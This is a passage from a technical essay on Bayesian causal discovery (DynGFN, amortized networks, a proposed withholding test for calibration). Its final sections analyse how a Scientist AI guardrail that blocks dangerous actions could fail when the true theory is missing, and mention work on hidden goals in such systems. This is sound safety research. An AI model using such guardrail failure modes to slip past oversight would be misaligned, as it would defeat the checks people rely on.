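Jain, Deleu and colleagues (2023), in *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, suggest allowing loops by removing the mask that stops DAG-GFlowNet from adding an arrow that closes a cycle. They argue that the sampler would then approximate a posterior over cyclic models, but they report no experiment.

The reward would have to change as well. DAG-GFlowNet scores each variable separately given its causes, and multiplying these scores gives a valid probability for the data only if the graph is acyclic. For the two-variable loop, the correct density is

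$$p(x,y) = |1 - ab|\;p_{N_X}(x - ay)\;p_{N_Y}(y - bx).$$

Without the factor $|1-ab|$, a loop model would score higher for predicting $X$ from $Y$ and $Y$ from $X$ at the same time, so any strongly correlated pair would appear to form a loop. With a correlation of 0.8, the loop's log-likelihood would exceed a single arrow's by about 0.51 per row, giving odds of more than $10^{22}$ to 1 after 100 rows, even if the real system had no loop. The estimated slopes would be 0.8 instead of 0.5.

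*DynGFN* (Atanackovic, Tong and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by using rates of change. Its data consist of pairs $(x, dx)$, where $x$ is the activity of each gene in a cell and $dx$ estimates how fast that activity is changing. Biologists can estimate such rates from single-cell RNA measurements, a technique called RNA velocity. An arrow from gene $j$ to gene $i$ means that $x_j$ affects $dx_i$. Two genes can therefore affect each other without creating a circular calculation, and the score again splits into one part per gene.

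DynGFN trains with the same balance condition as DAG-GFlowNet. A second network supplies the parameters for each graph, and the reward is

$$R(G) = \exp\!\big(-\lVert dx - \widehat{dx}\rVert^2 - \lambda_0\,|G|\big),$$

where $\widehat{dx}$ is the predicted rate of change, $|G|$ is the number of arrows and $\lambda_0$ sets the penalty for each one. Treating each gene's causes separately reduces the search for 20 genes from $2^{400}$ graphs to about $2^{24}$ sets of causes. Like the simpler GFlowNets, DynGFN needs a new training run for each dataset.

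The width of DynGFN's posterior depends partly on the developers' settings. DynGFN does not divide the squared error in its reward by an estimated noise variance, so changing the units of the data changes the relative probabilities of the graphs it samples. It also uses a single set of parameters for each graph, which leaves out uncertainty about the size of the effects.

### How well DynGFN represents uncertainty

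Atanackovic and colleagues first compared DynGFN with NOTEARS, a method restricted to DAGs, on systems of three variables. On the cyclic system, DynGFN had an AUROC of 1.0 and NOTEARS had 0.58. NOTEARS also scored only 0.57 on the acyclic system, so the loop does not explain its low score on the cyclic one. DynGFN scored 0.21 on the acyclic system, and its results varied between runs.

For larger tests, the DynGFN paper adds exact copies of some variables to a simulated system, which gives a known posterior with many equally good graphs. If $v'$ always equals $v$, the data cannot show which of the two affects a third variable. Ten such choices give $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ equally good graphs. The paper also uses real measurements of five genes involved in cell division, for which it identifies 81 admissible graphs. The table compares DynGFN with versions of BCD Nets and DiBS adapted to the same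 kind of data. "Errors" is the average number of wrong arrows relative to the closest admissible graph.

| Data | Method | Errors | AUROC | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 20 variables | DynGFN | 6.7 | 0.94 | 351 |
| | BCD Nets | 5.5 | 0.89 | 701 |
| | DiBS | 28.5 | 0.51 | 7,935 |
| Nonlinear, 20 variables | DynGFN | 32.6 | 0.67 | 193 |
| | BCD Nets | 192.9 | 0.50 | 9,109 |
| | DiBS | 48.1 | 0.53 | 8,717 |
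| Five real genes | DynGFN | 5.1 | 0.58 | 40 |
| | BCD Nets | 10.1 | 0.53 | 587 |
| | DiBS | 9.6 | 0.51 | 561 |

DynGFN had the lowest KL divergence on all three datasets, and Atanackovic and colleagues conclude that it represents the posterior better than the other methods. But its divergences are large in absolute terms. A sampler that ignored the data and included each arrow independently, at a rate matching the true number of arrows, would have a divergence of about 144 on the 20-variable systems and 10 on the five genes. These figures assume that the reported divergences use natural logarithms and average over the admissible graphs, which seems likely because the opposite direction would give infinite values here.

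On the linear system, DynGFN's graphs had few errors but its divergence was high, which suggests that it put most of its probability on graphs that were nearly right and far too little on the admissible ones. The gene results are even weaker, since an empty graph would have only 7 errors. A faster successor, described in *Causal Inference in Gene Regulatory Networks with GFlowNet* (2023), raised the AUROC on the same genes by 0.14 and reduced the errors by 0.44.

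### Loops in networks trained across datasets

Recent amortized networks for causal discovery still train almost entirely on acyclic graphs, but they differ in whether their output can contain a cycle. *Arrow* (Thompson, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) predicts which variables are connected and an ordering of the variables, then directs every edge from the earlier variable to the later one, so its output can never contain a cycle, whatever the data.

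*TabCausal* (2026) predicts each arrow separately and has no explicit penalty for cycles. It could therefore assign a high probability to both $X \to Y$ and $Y \to X$, but training never rewards that answer because the simulator produces only DAGs. An optional last step removes any cycles from the predicted graph.

*CauScale* (2026) reports how often its network predicts graphs with cycles. There were no cycles on graph sizes covered by training or on simulated gene data, but some appeared when the graph size and the mechanisms were both unfamiliar. The program removes the lowest-scoring arrow from each cycle until none remain. The simulated worlds had no loops, so these cycles were errors, but removing them also removes a possible warning that the network was outside its training distribution.

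*FoundCause* (2026) is a partial exception. Its training graphs can contain cycles, but only in tasks that mix several subpopulations. Such a cycle presumably means that an arrow points in opposite directions in different groups, which is different from two variables affecting each other within the same unit.

No one appears to have published an amortized network trained on equilibrium data from cyclic SCMs, or an experiment that trains a network on acyclic worlds, tests it on cyclic ones and scores its confidence.

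The linear Gaussian loop needs no experiment, because after rescaling, its data have exactly the same distribution as data from an acyclic pair with a correlation of 0.8. A network must therefore give the same output for both, and a well-trained one with a symmetric prior splits its probability evenly between the two directions. AVICI would also give some probability to arrows both ways, but no more than it would for the acyclic pair.

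Nonlinear or non-Gaussian feedback loops may produce data unlike any in training, so we could not infer a network's confidence even from the exact posterior.

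## How to test a network by withholding a class of mechanisms

Nobody can tell in advance whether a network trained on acyclic worlds would give confident or uncertain estimates for data from a nonlinear feedback loop. An experiment could settle this by comparing two networks that differ only in whether their training worlds include loops. The same design works for hidden confounders and unfamiliar functions.

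Published studies include several parts of this test. Montagna and colleagues kept CSIvA's architecture and number of training datasets fixed while varying the mechanism classes in training. They tested across classes but scored only the predicted graphs. Balazadeh and colleagues measured interval coverage on withheld function families. However, they did not train a narrow network on the most complex functions, so they had no matching network to show how wide the intervals should have been. The rows marked "Proposal" do not come from these studies.

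| Part of the test | Origin |
|---|---|
| Same architecture and dataset count, different mechanism classes | Montagna and colleagues |
| Coverage at every nominal level on withheld functions | Balazadeh and colleagues |
| Detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate | Schmitt and colleagues |
| Comparison with an exact posterior under the training prior | Dhir and colleagues |
| Exact posteriors with and without the withheld class | Proposal |
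| Interval width relative to a fully trained network | Proposal |
| Share of wrong intervals that raise no alarm | Proposal |

### The networks and their training data

The simulator behind DAG-FM, from Chen and colleagues, is a convenient starting point because it draws the family of each mechanism at random from a list. A developer could extend it to six classes, alongside ordinary linear worlds that every network trains on:

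- nonlinear functions with additive noise;
- post-nonlinear functions;
- functions in which the spread of the noise depends on the causes;
- threshold functions, which jump at some value of the cause;
- hidden confounders;
- feedback loops that settle at a stable equilibrium.

The full network trains on all six classes, and six restricted networks each train on five, each leaving out a different one. With three random starts per network, as in the CSIvA study, the experiment takes 21 training runs. Every network then receives the same new datasets from all six classes. The full network's scores show how hard each class is. If it also does badly on feedback loops, a poor score from the network trained without them is weak evidence that unfamiliarity is the cause.

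Fixing the total number of datasets gives restricted networks slightly more datasets per class. With 15,000 datasets split equally among classes, the full network trains on 2,500 from each of the six classes, while a restricted network trains on 3,000 from each of its five. Training a second full network on 18,000 datasets, 3,000 per class, would show whether this difference matters.

All the networks need a target that is defined in every class. The average of $Y$ after an intervention sets $X$ to a given value is defined in all six classes, as long as the loops remain stable under the intervention. A distribution over DAGs doesn't work because it has no entry for a hidden confounder or a loop. Row counts, noise levels and the scaling of variables should also match across classes as far as possible.

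A developer could also make the class rare instead of removing it. If one dataset in 1,000 comes from the class, a training set of 15,000 datasets contains about 15 examples, which may be too few for the network to learn from. Repeating the training at rates of one in 100 and one in 10 would show how many examples it needs.

### Checking that the class is really absent

Deleting a class from the list may not remove it from the training data. DAG-FM's simulator also uses random forests, whose outputs are step functions, and discretizes some variables after simulation. Both can produce jumps, so a developer who withholds threshold functions has to remove the forests and the discretization too. The simulator's general mechanism, which takes the noise as another input, can also produce functions like those in several of the named families.

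A training class may also produce nearly the same data as the withheld one. To check this, a developer can search the remaining classes for the world closest to each withheld world, as measured by relative entropy $d$. This is the average amount per row by which the true world's log-likelihood exceeds its substitute's. With 1,000 rows and $d = 0.01$, the expected total advantage is 10, or odds of about 22,000 to 1. With $d = 0.0001$ it is 0.1, so the two worlds are practically indistinguishable. For the linear Gaussian loops and hidden confounders in the earlier examples, $d$ is zero.

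Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) note in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* that when the true theory is missing from the prior and the observations are independent draws, the posterior concentrates on the theories with the smallest relative entropy to the truth. On a large dataset, a restricted network should therefore return the effect that holds in the closest substitute among its training worlds. If it returns a different effect, the network has added an error beyond the one caused by withholding the true mechanism.

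Searching for the closest world is difficult when the mechanisms are random neural networks. An easier check is to train a classifier to tell whether a dataset came from the withheld class or the training classes. High accuracy on new datasets shows that the classes differ detectably. Accuracy near 50% is weaker evidence that they do not, because the classifier may be poor.

For some classes, theory establishes what unlimited data can identify. Chen and colleagues prove that if the effect variable is known, the observed distribution identifies which of their four mechanism families produced it. They assume that there are no hidden confounders and that every mechanism belongs to one of the four families, so their result does not cover the last two classes in the list.

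### Exact posteriors with and without the class

A network should sometimes be uncertain about the true graph or effect. In the earlier Gumbel example, it should give each direction 50% if training mixed the two models equally. If the simulator produces three linear datasets for every nonlinear one, it should give the linear model's direction 75%. A score based only on the true direction would penalize a network for doubt that the data justify.

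As with hidden confounders, the data can determine an effect only if all worlds with the same observed distribution have the same effect. The consistency theorem of Balazadeh and colleagues holds for almost every world drawn from the prior, but it doesn't guarantee consistency for the withheld class, which lies outside the restricted prior.

With exact posteriors under both priors, a developer can divide the restricted network's extra penalty into two parts. Let $p_{\text{full}}$ and $p_{\text{res}}$ be the exact posteriors with and without the withheld class, and let $q_{\text{res}}$ be the restricted network's output. Averaged over test worlds from the withheld class,

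$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p_{\text{full}}(z\mid D)}{q_{\text{res}}(z\mid D)}\right] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p_{\text{full}}(z\mid D)}{p_{\text{res}}(z\mid D)}\right]}_{\text{error of the prior}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p_{\text{res}}(z\mid D)}{q_{\text{res}}(z\mid D)}\right]}_{\text{error of the network}}.$$

The network's contribution can be negative. Suppose the true direction has a probability of 90% under the full posterior, 2% under the restricted posterior and 10% in the network's output. The prior then contributes 3.81 and the network −1.61, because the network's approximation error happens to give the true direction more probability than the restricted posterior does. A developer who saw only the total of 2.20 would not know that a better-trained network could do worse.

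The table gives some possible results for one large dataset, with each entry showing the probability of the true direction.

| Exact, full prior | Exact, restricted prior | Restricted network | Source of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 5% | The prior |
| 95% | 60% | 5% | Mostly the network |
| 50% | 50% | 5% | The network, on a question the data cannot settle |
| 50% | 1% | 1% | The prior, with no trace in the data |

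Exact posteriors are practical to compute for linear Gaussian worlds, polynomials with normal noise and mechanisms with only a few parameters. For example, a threshold function with an unknown slope, jump position and jump size has three parameters. A grid with 100 values of each has a million combinations, so 1,000 rows require about a billion density calculations, which a modern computer can do in seconds or minutes. For richer mechanisms, MCMC or importance sampling must approximate the posterior. The developer should first test the approximation method on worlds drawn from the prior it assumes, where its 95% intervals should contain the true value 95% of the time.

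### Scores for confidence and for warnings

The log score, the same penalty as in training, combines accuracy and confidence in one number. A few terrible predictions can dominate it, and it is infinite if a network gives the true answer zero probability. Coverage at several levels, such as 50%, 80%, 95% and 99%, shows where the intervals fail.

Interval width helps explain the failure. Suppose a restricted network's 95% intervals cover the true effect in only 60% of withheld worlds. If they are a third as wide as the full network's, the restricted network is producing intervals suited to an easy problem when the problem is unfamiliar. If they are equally wide, they are probably centered on the wrong values. A network with 100% coverage and intervals ten times as wide as the full network's is not overconfident, but its intervals may be too wide to be useful. Where the exact full posterior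 is available, it can be used to check the full network's widths.

The test should also record whether a warning accompanies the bad intervals. A developer can use the summary-space distance of Schmitt and colleagues, with the threshold set to flag 5% of familiar datasets. Suppose it then flags 700 of 1,000 withheld worlds, and the 95% intervals miss the true value in 120 of the other 300. Even with this 70% detection rate, a user who discarded every flagged dataset would get only 60% coverage on the remaining withheld worlds.

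Even if a network detects 70% of datasets from the withheld class and falsely flags only 5% of the others, most of its alarms can be false in use. If one real dataset in 100 comes from the withheld class, 10,000 datasets produce about 70 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so only about 12% of the alarms are correct. Plotting the detection rate against the false-alarm rate lets users choose a threshold based on how harmful missed detections and false alarms are in their work.

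### How many test worlds rare errors require

With 1,000 test worlds, a calibrated 99% interval misses the true value about 10 times, give or take 3. A calibrated 99.9% interval misses about once, and in 37% of such tests it never misses. A test with no misses is weak evidence that the 99.9% interval is calibrated, because the same result would occur about 5% of the time if the true miss rate were 0.3%, three times the nominal rate.

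Suppose the true miss rate of a 99.9% interval is 0.2%, twice what it should be. With 1,000 worlds, a test with a false-alarm rate of at most 5% would raise an alarm only after at least four misses, which would happen about 14% of the time. With 10,000 worlds, the threshold would be 16 misses, and the test would detect the problem about 84% of the time.

These numbers require independent worlds. Patients in one dataset may share errors, so querying 1,000 of them does not produce 1,000 independent tests. If patients in the same dataset share their errors completely, 10 datasets of 100 patients each count as only 10 tests. The developer should also draw test worlds separately from each class, because a random sample of 1,000 worlds contains only about one from a class that the simulator produces once in 1,000 draws.

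### A threshold that the data do not reach

Some mechanisms remain invisible because the relevant event has not happened yet. Let $X$ be a drug dose on a standardized scale, normally distributed with mean zero and variance 1. The outcome follows

$$Y = \begin{cases} 0.5X + N & \text{if } X \le 4,\\ 0.5X - 5 + N & \text{if } X > 4,\end{cases}$$

where $N$ is standard normal noise. Higher doses help until the drug becomes toxic. Setting the dose to 5 gives an average outcome of −2.5, but without the threshold it would give 2.5.

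A standard normal variable exceeds 4 about three times in 100,000 draws, so about 97% of 1,000-row datasets contain no such value. The developer would need roughly 95,000 rows for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

Suppose the restricted prior allows only straight lines through zero with known noise. After 1,000 rows, its exact posterior typically gives a 95% interval from 2.2 to 2.8 for the average outcome at a dose of 5. The true value is more than 30 posterior standard deviations away. Datasets from the threshold world and its straight-line twin can differ only if at least one row has a dose above 4, which has a probability of 3.1%. A detector with a 5% false-alarm rate can therefore detect the threshold world at most 8.1% of the time.

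If the prior gives this threshold world a probability of 1% and no row exceeds 4, the posterior probability is still exactly 1%, because the rows fit both worlds equally well. The prediction above the threshold therefore depends on the prior alone.

One row beyond the threshold greatly changes the exact answer. At a dose of 4.2, the outcome would typically be 5 noise standard deviations below the straight line. An outcome that low raises the odds in favour of the threshold world from 1:99 to about 2,700:1. Under the restricted prior, the same row lowers the predicted outcome at a dose of 5 by only about 0.1.

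A trained network may not react to that row even if its prior includes the threshold. If 1% of 15,000 training datasets have this mechanism, only about five of those 150 contain a row above 4. That is probably too few for the network to learn that a single row can be decisive. It can still learn from the simulated interventions that a jump occurs in 1% of worlds, but only if the training queries include doses above 4. The developer therefore has to choose those doses deliberately instead of drawing them from the observed distribution.

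### Broader priors, reserved probability, abstention and experiments

The table compares four responses to this problem with the original prior. It assumes 1,000 rows, none above 4.

| Response | Answer for a dose of 5 | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line prior only | 95% interval from 2.2 to 2.8 | A confident error if there is a threshold |
| Broader prior | About 11% probability that the jump occurs by 5 | More uncertainty in ordinary worlds |
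| 5% reserved probability | 95% interval from 0 to 2.9; 99% interval from −8 to 8 | Little information about what might go wrong |
| Abstention beyond the observed doses | None | No answer even when the line continues |
| Experiment on ten units | −2.5, give or take 0.6 | Ten units receive a toxic dose |

The broader prior in the table gives half the worlds a jump of the same size, at a dose drawn uniformly between 0 and 10. The largest of 1,000 observed doses is usually about 3.2, so the data rule out jumps at doses well below that but not at higher ones. The right answer gets only 11% probability because many of the remaining possible jumps occur at doses above 5. Broadening the prior also covers only mechanisms that someone thought to simulate, and it can make a previously identifiable answer ambiguous, as the Gumbel example shows.

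Reserving probability means mixing the network's output with a much wider distribution $r(z)$:

$$\tilde q(z\mid D) = (1-\varepsilon)\,q(z\mid D) + \varepsilon\,r(z).$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is 5% and $r$ is spread evenly from −10 to 10. On ordinary worlds, the log score gets worse by at most 0.05. In the threshold world, the penalty falls from about 499 to 6, but the 95% interval still misses the truth. Changing that interval would require a larger $\varepsilon$, and observational data cannot determine how large it should be. $\varepsilon$ also stays the same however well the familiar worlds fit, unless $r$ comes with its own model of the data.

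Abstention depends on which check triggers it. In this example, a check on the whole dataset almost always passes because the data look like those from a straight line, but a check on the query would flag 5 because it lies beyond every observed dose. Neither check is designed to catch a hidden confounder, so the test should score abstention separately for each class, using the share of queries answered and the coverage among those answers.

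An experiment can provide new evidence that exposes a missing hypothesis, but a program that chose experiments by expected information gain could pass over it. In the earlier confounding example, the effect was 0.2 but the slope in 10,000 observational rows was 0.5. Under a prior without hidden confounders, the expected information gain about the effect from 300 randomized rows would be only about 0.015. Under the 50:50 prior, the same rows would have an expected gain of nearly 0.69 about which world is real.

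### Scientist AI and missing theories

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose Scientist AI, a design for an AI system without goals of its own. Its world model generates causal theories in proportion to their posterior probability, and its inference machine answers questions by averaging over those theories. The inference machine is an amortized network that could, in principle, train entirely on data simulated from the theories. The world model serves as the network's generator prior.

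According to the proposal, simulation can train the network on situations that are rare in real data but important when risks are high, and more computation would bring the network's answers closer to a single correct probability. But that probability is correct only according to the world model. If no theory in the world model contains the drug's threshold, more simulated data would only bring the network's answer closer to the wrong interval.

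*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* acknowledges that the search may miss good theories. It compares the search to looking for mountains with only an altimeter, where the one way to guarantee finding them all is to visit every place. As a partial remedy, it proposes giving the system all existing human scientific theories as candidates. For errors within the theories already found, it suggests putting confidence intervals around the predicted probabilities and setting stricter safety limits when those intervals are wide. It calls this "computational uncertainty" because more computation can reduce it without new real data.

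Two features of the design could make unprecedented mechanisms harder to represent. The prior falls exponentially with the length of a theory's description, so a theory with a threshold that takes ten extra bits to describe starts with 1/1,024 of the probability of the same theory without the threshold. If the data never reach the threshold, that ratio doesn't change. The inference machine may also help to estimate how well each theory fits the data, and according to the proposal, it is likely to underestimate the fit of theories that take a lot of computation. The network's errors could then enter the prior in the next round of training, making it harder to tell them apart from errors in the prior itself, as the withholding test requires.

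The proposed guardrail, a filter that blocks dangerous actions, relies on more than average predictions because it can reject an action that is harmful under only some sufficiently plausible interpretations of a safety rule. The 2024 paper by Bengio and colleagues formalizes this for theories about the world. Its method ranks theories by posterior probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined probability of itself and all higher-ranked theories. The guardrail then uses the highest probability of harm that any remaining theory predicts.

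If $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times the true theory's prior probability, the true theory stays in this set at all times with probability at least $1-\delta$. In the drug example, suppose the threshold theory has a prior probability of 1% and $\delta$ is 5%. With $\alpha$ below 0.0005, the guardrail would treat a dose of 5 as harmful, even though averaging over theories puts the probability of harm from the threshold at only 1%. If the prior probability is 1/1,024, $\alpha$ must be below about 0.00005. If the prior probability is zero, no value of $\alpha$ provides the guarantee.

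Bengio and colleagues tested the rule in a simple game with ten actions, in which any reward above a limit causes an explosion. With a very small $\alpha$, the guardrail prevented most explosions but rejected almost every action, so rewards were low. With a large $\alpha$, it usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion. The true theory was always among the 1,024 candidates, each with the same prior probability. Removing the true theory before the game starts would be a simple withholding test, because the exact posterior takes little computation. The paper lists the effect of a network's approximation errors as an open problem.

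*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests rejecting queries whose premises are nearly impossible and deferring to humans in ambiguous or risky cases. This rule could catch the drug query if it used the observed distribution, in which doses above 5 occur about three times in ten million. For research, the paper proposes choosing experiments by expected information gain and using the guardrail to exclude dangerous ones. But if the threshold theory is missing, the guardrail could approve the toxic dose for the same reason the prediction was wrong.

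A later version, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), states that the posterior itself can be mistaken because of a misspecified model, too little data or a bad prior. The system can return "noprediction" instead of a probability, and its guardrail does so when answering would raise the predicted log-odds of harm too far above those of abstaining. The paper's safety argument concerns hidden goals in the network and does not cover harm from honest mistakes due to limited data or computation. If the system has no theory that includes the threshold, its predicted harm from a dose of 5 could be low, and the guardrail would then release the wrong answer.
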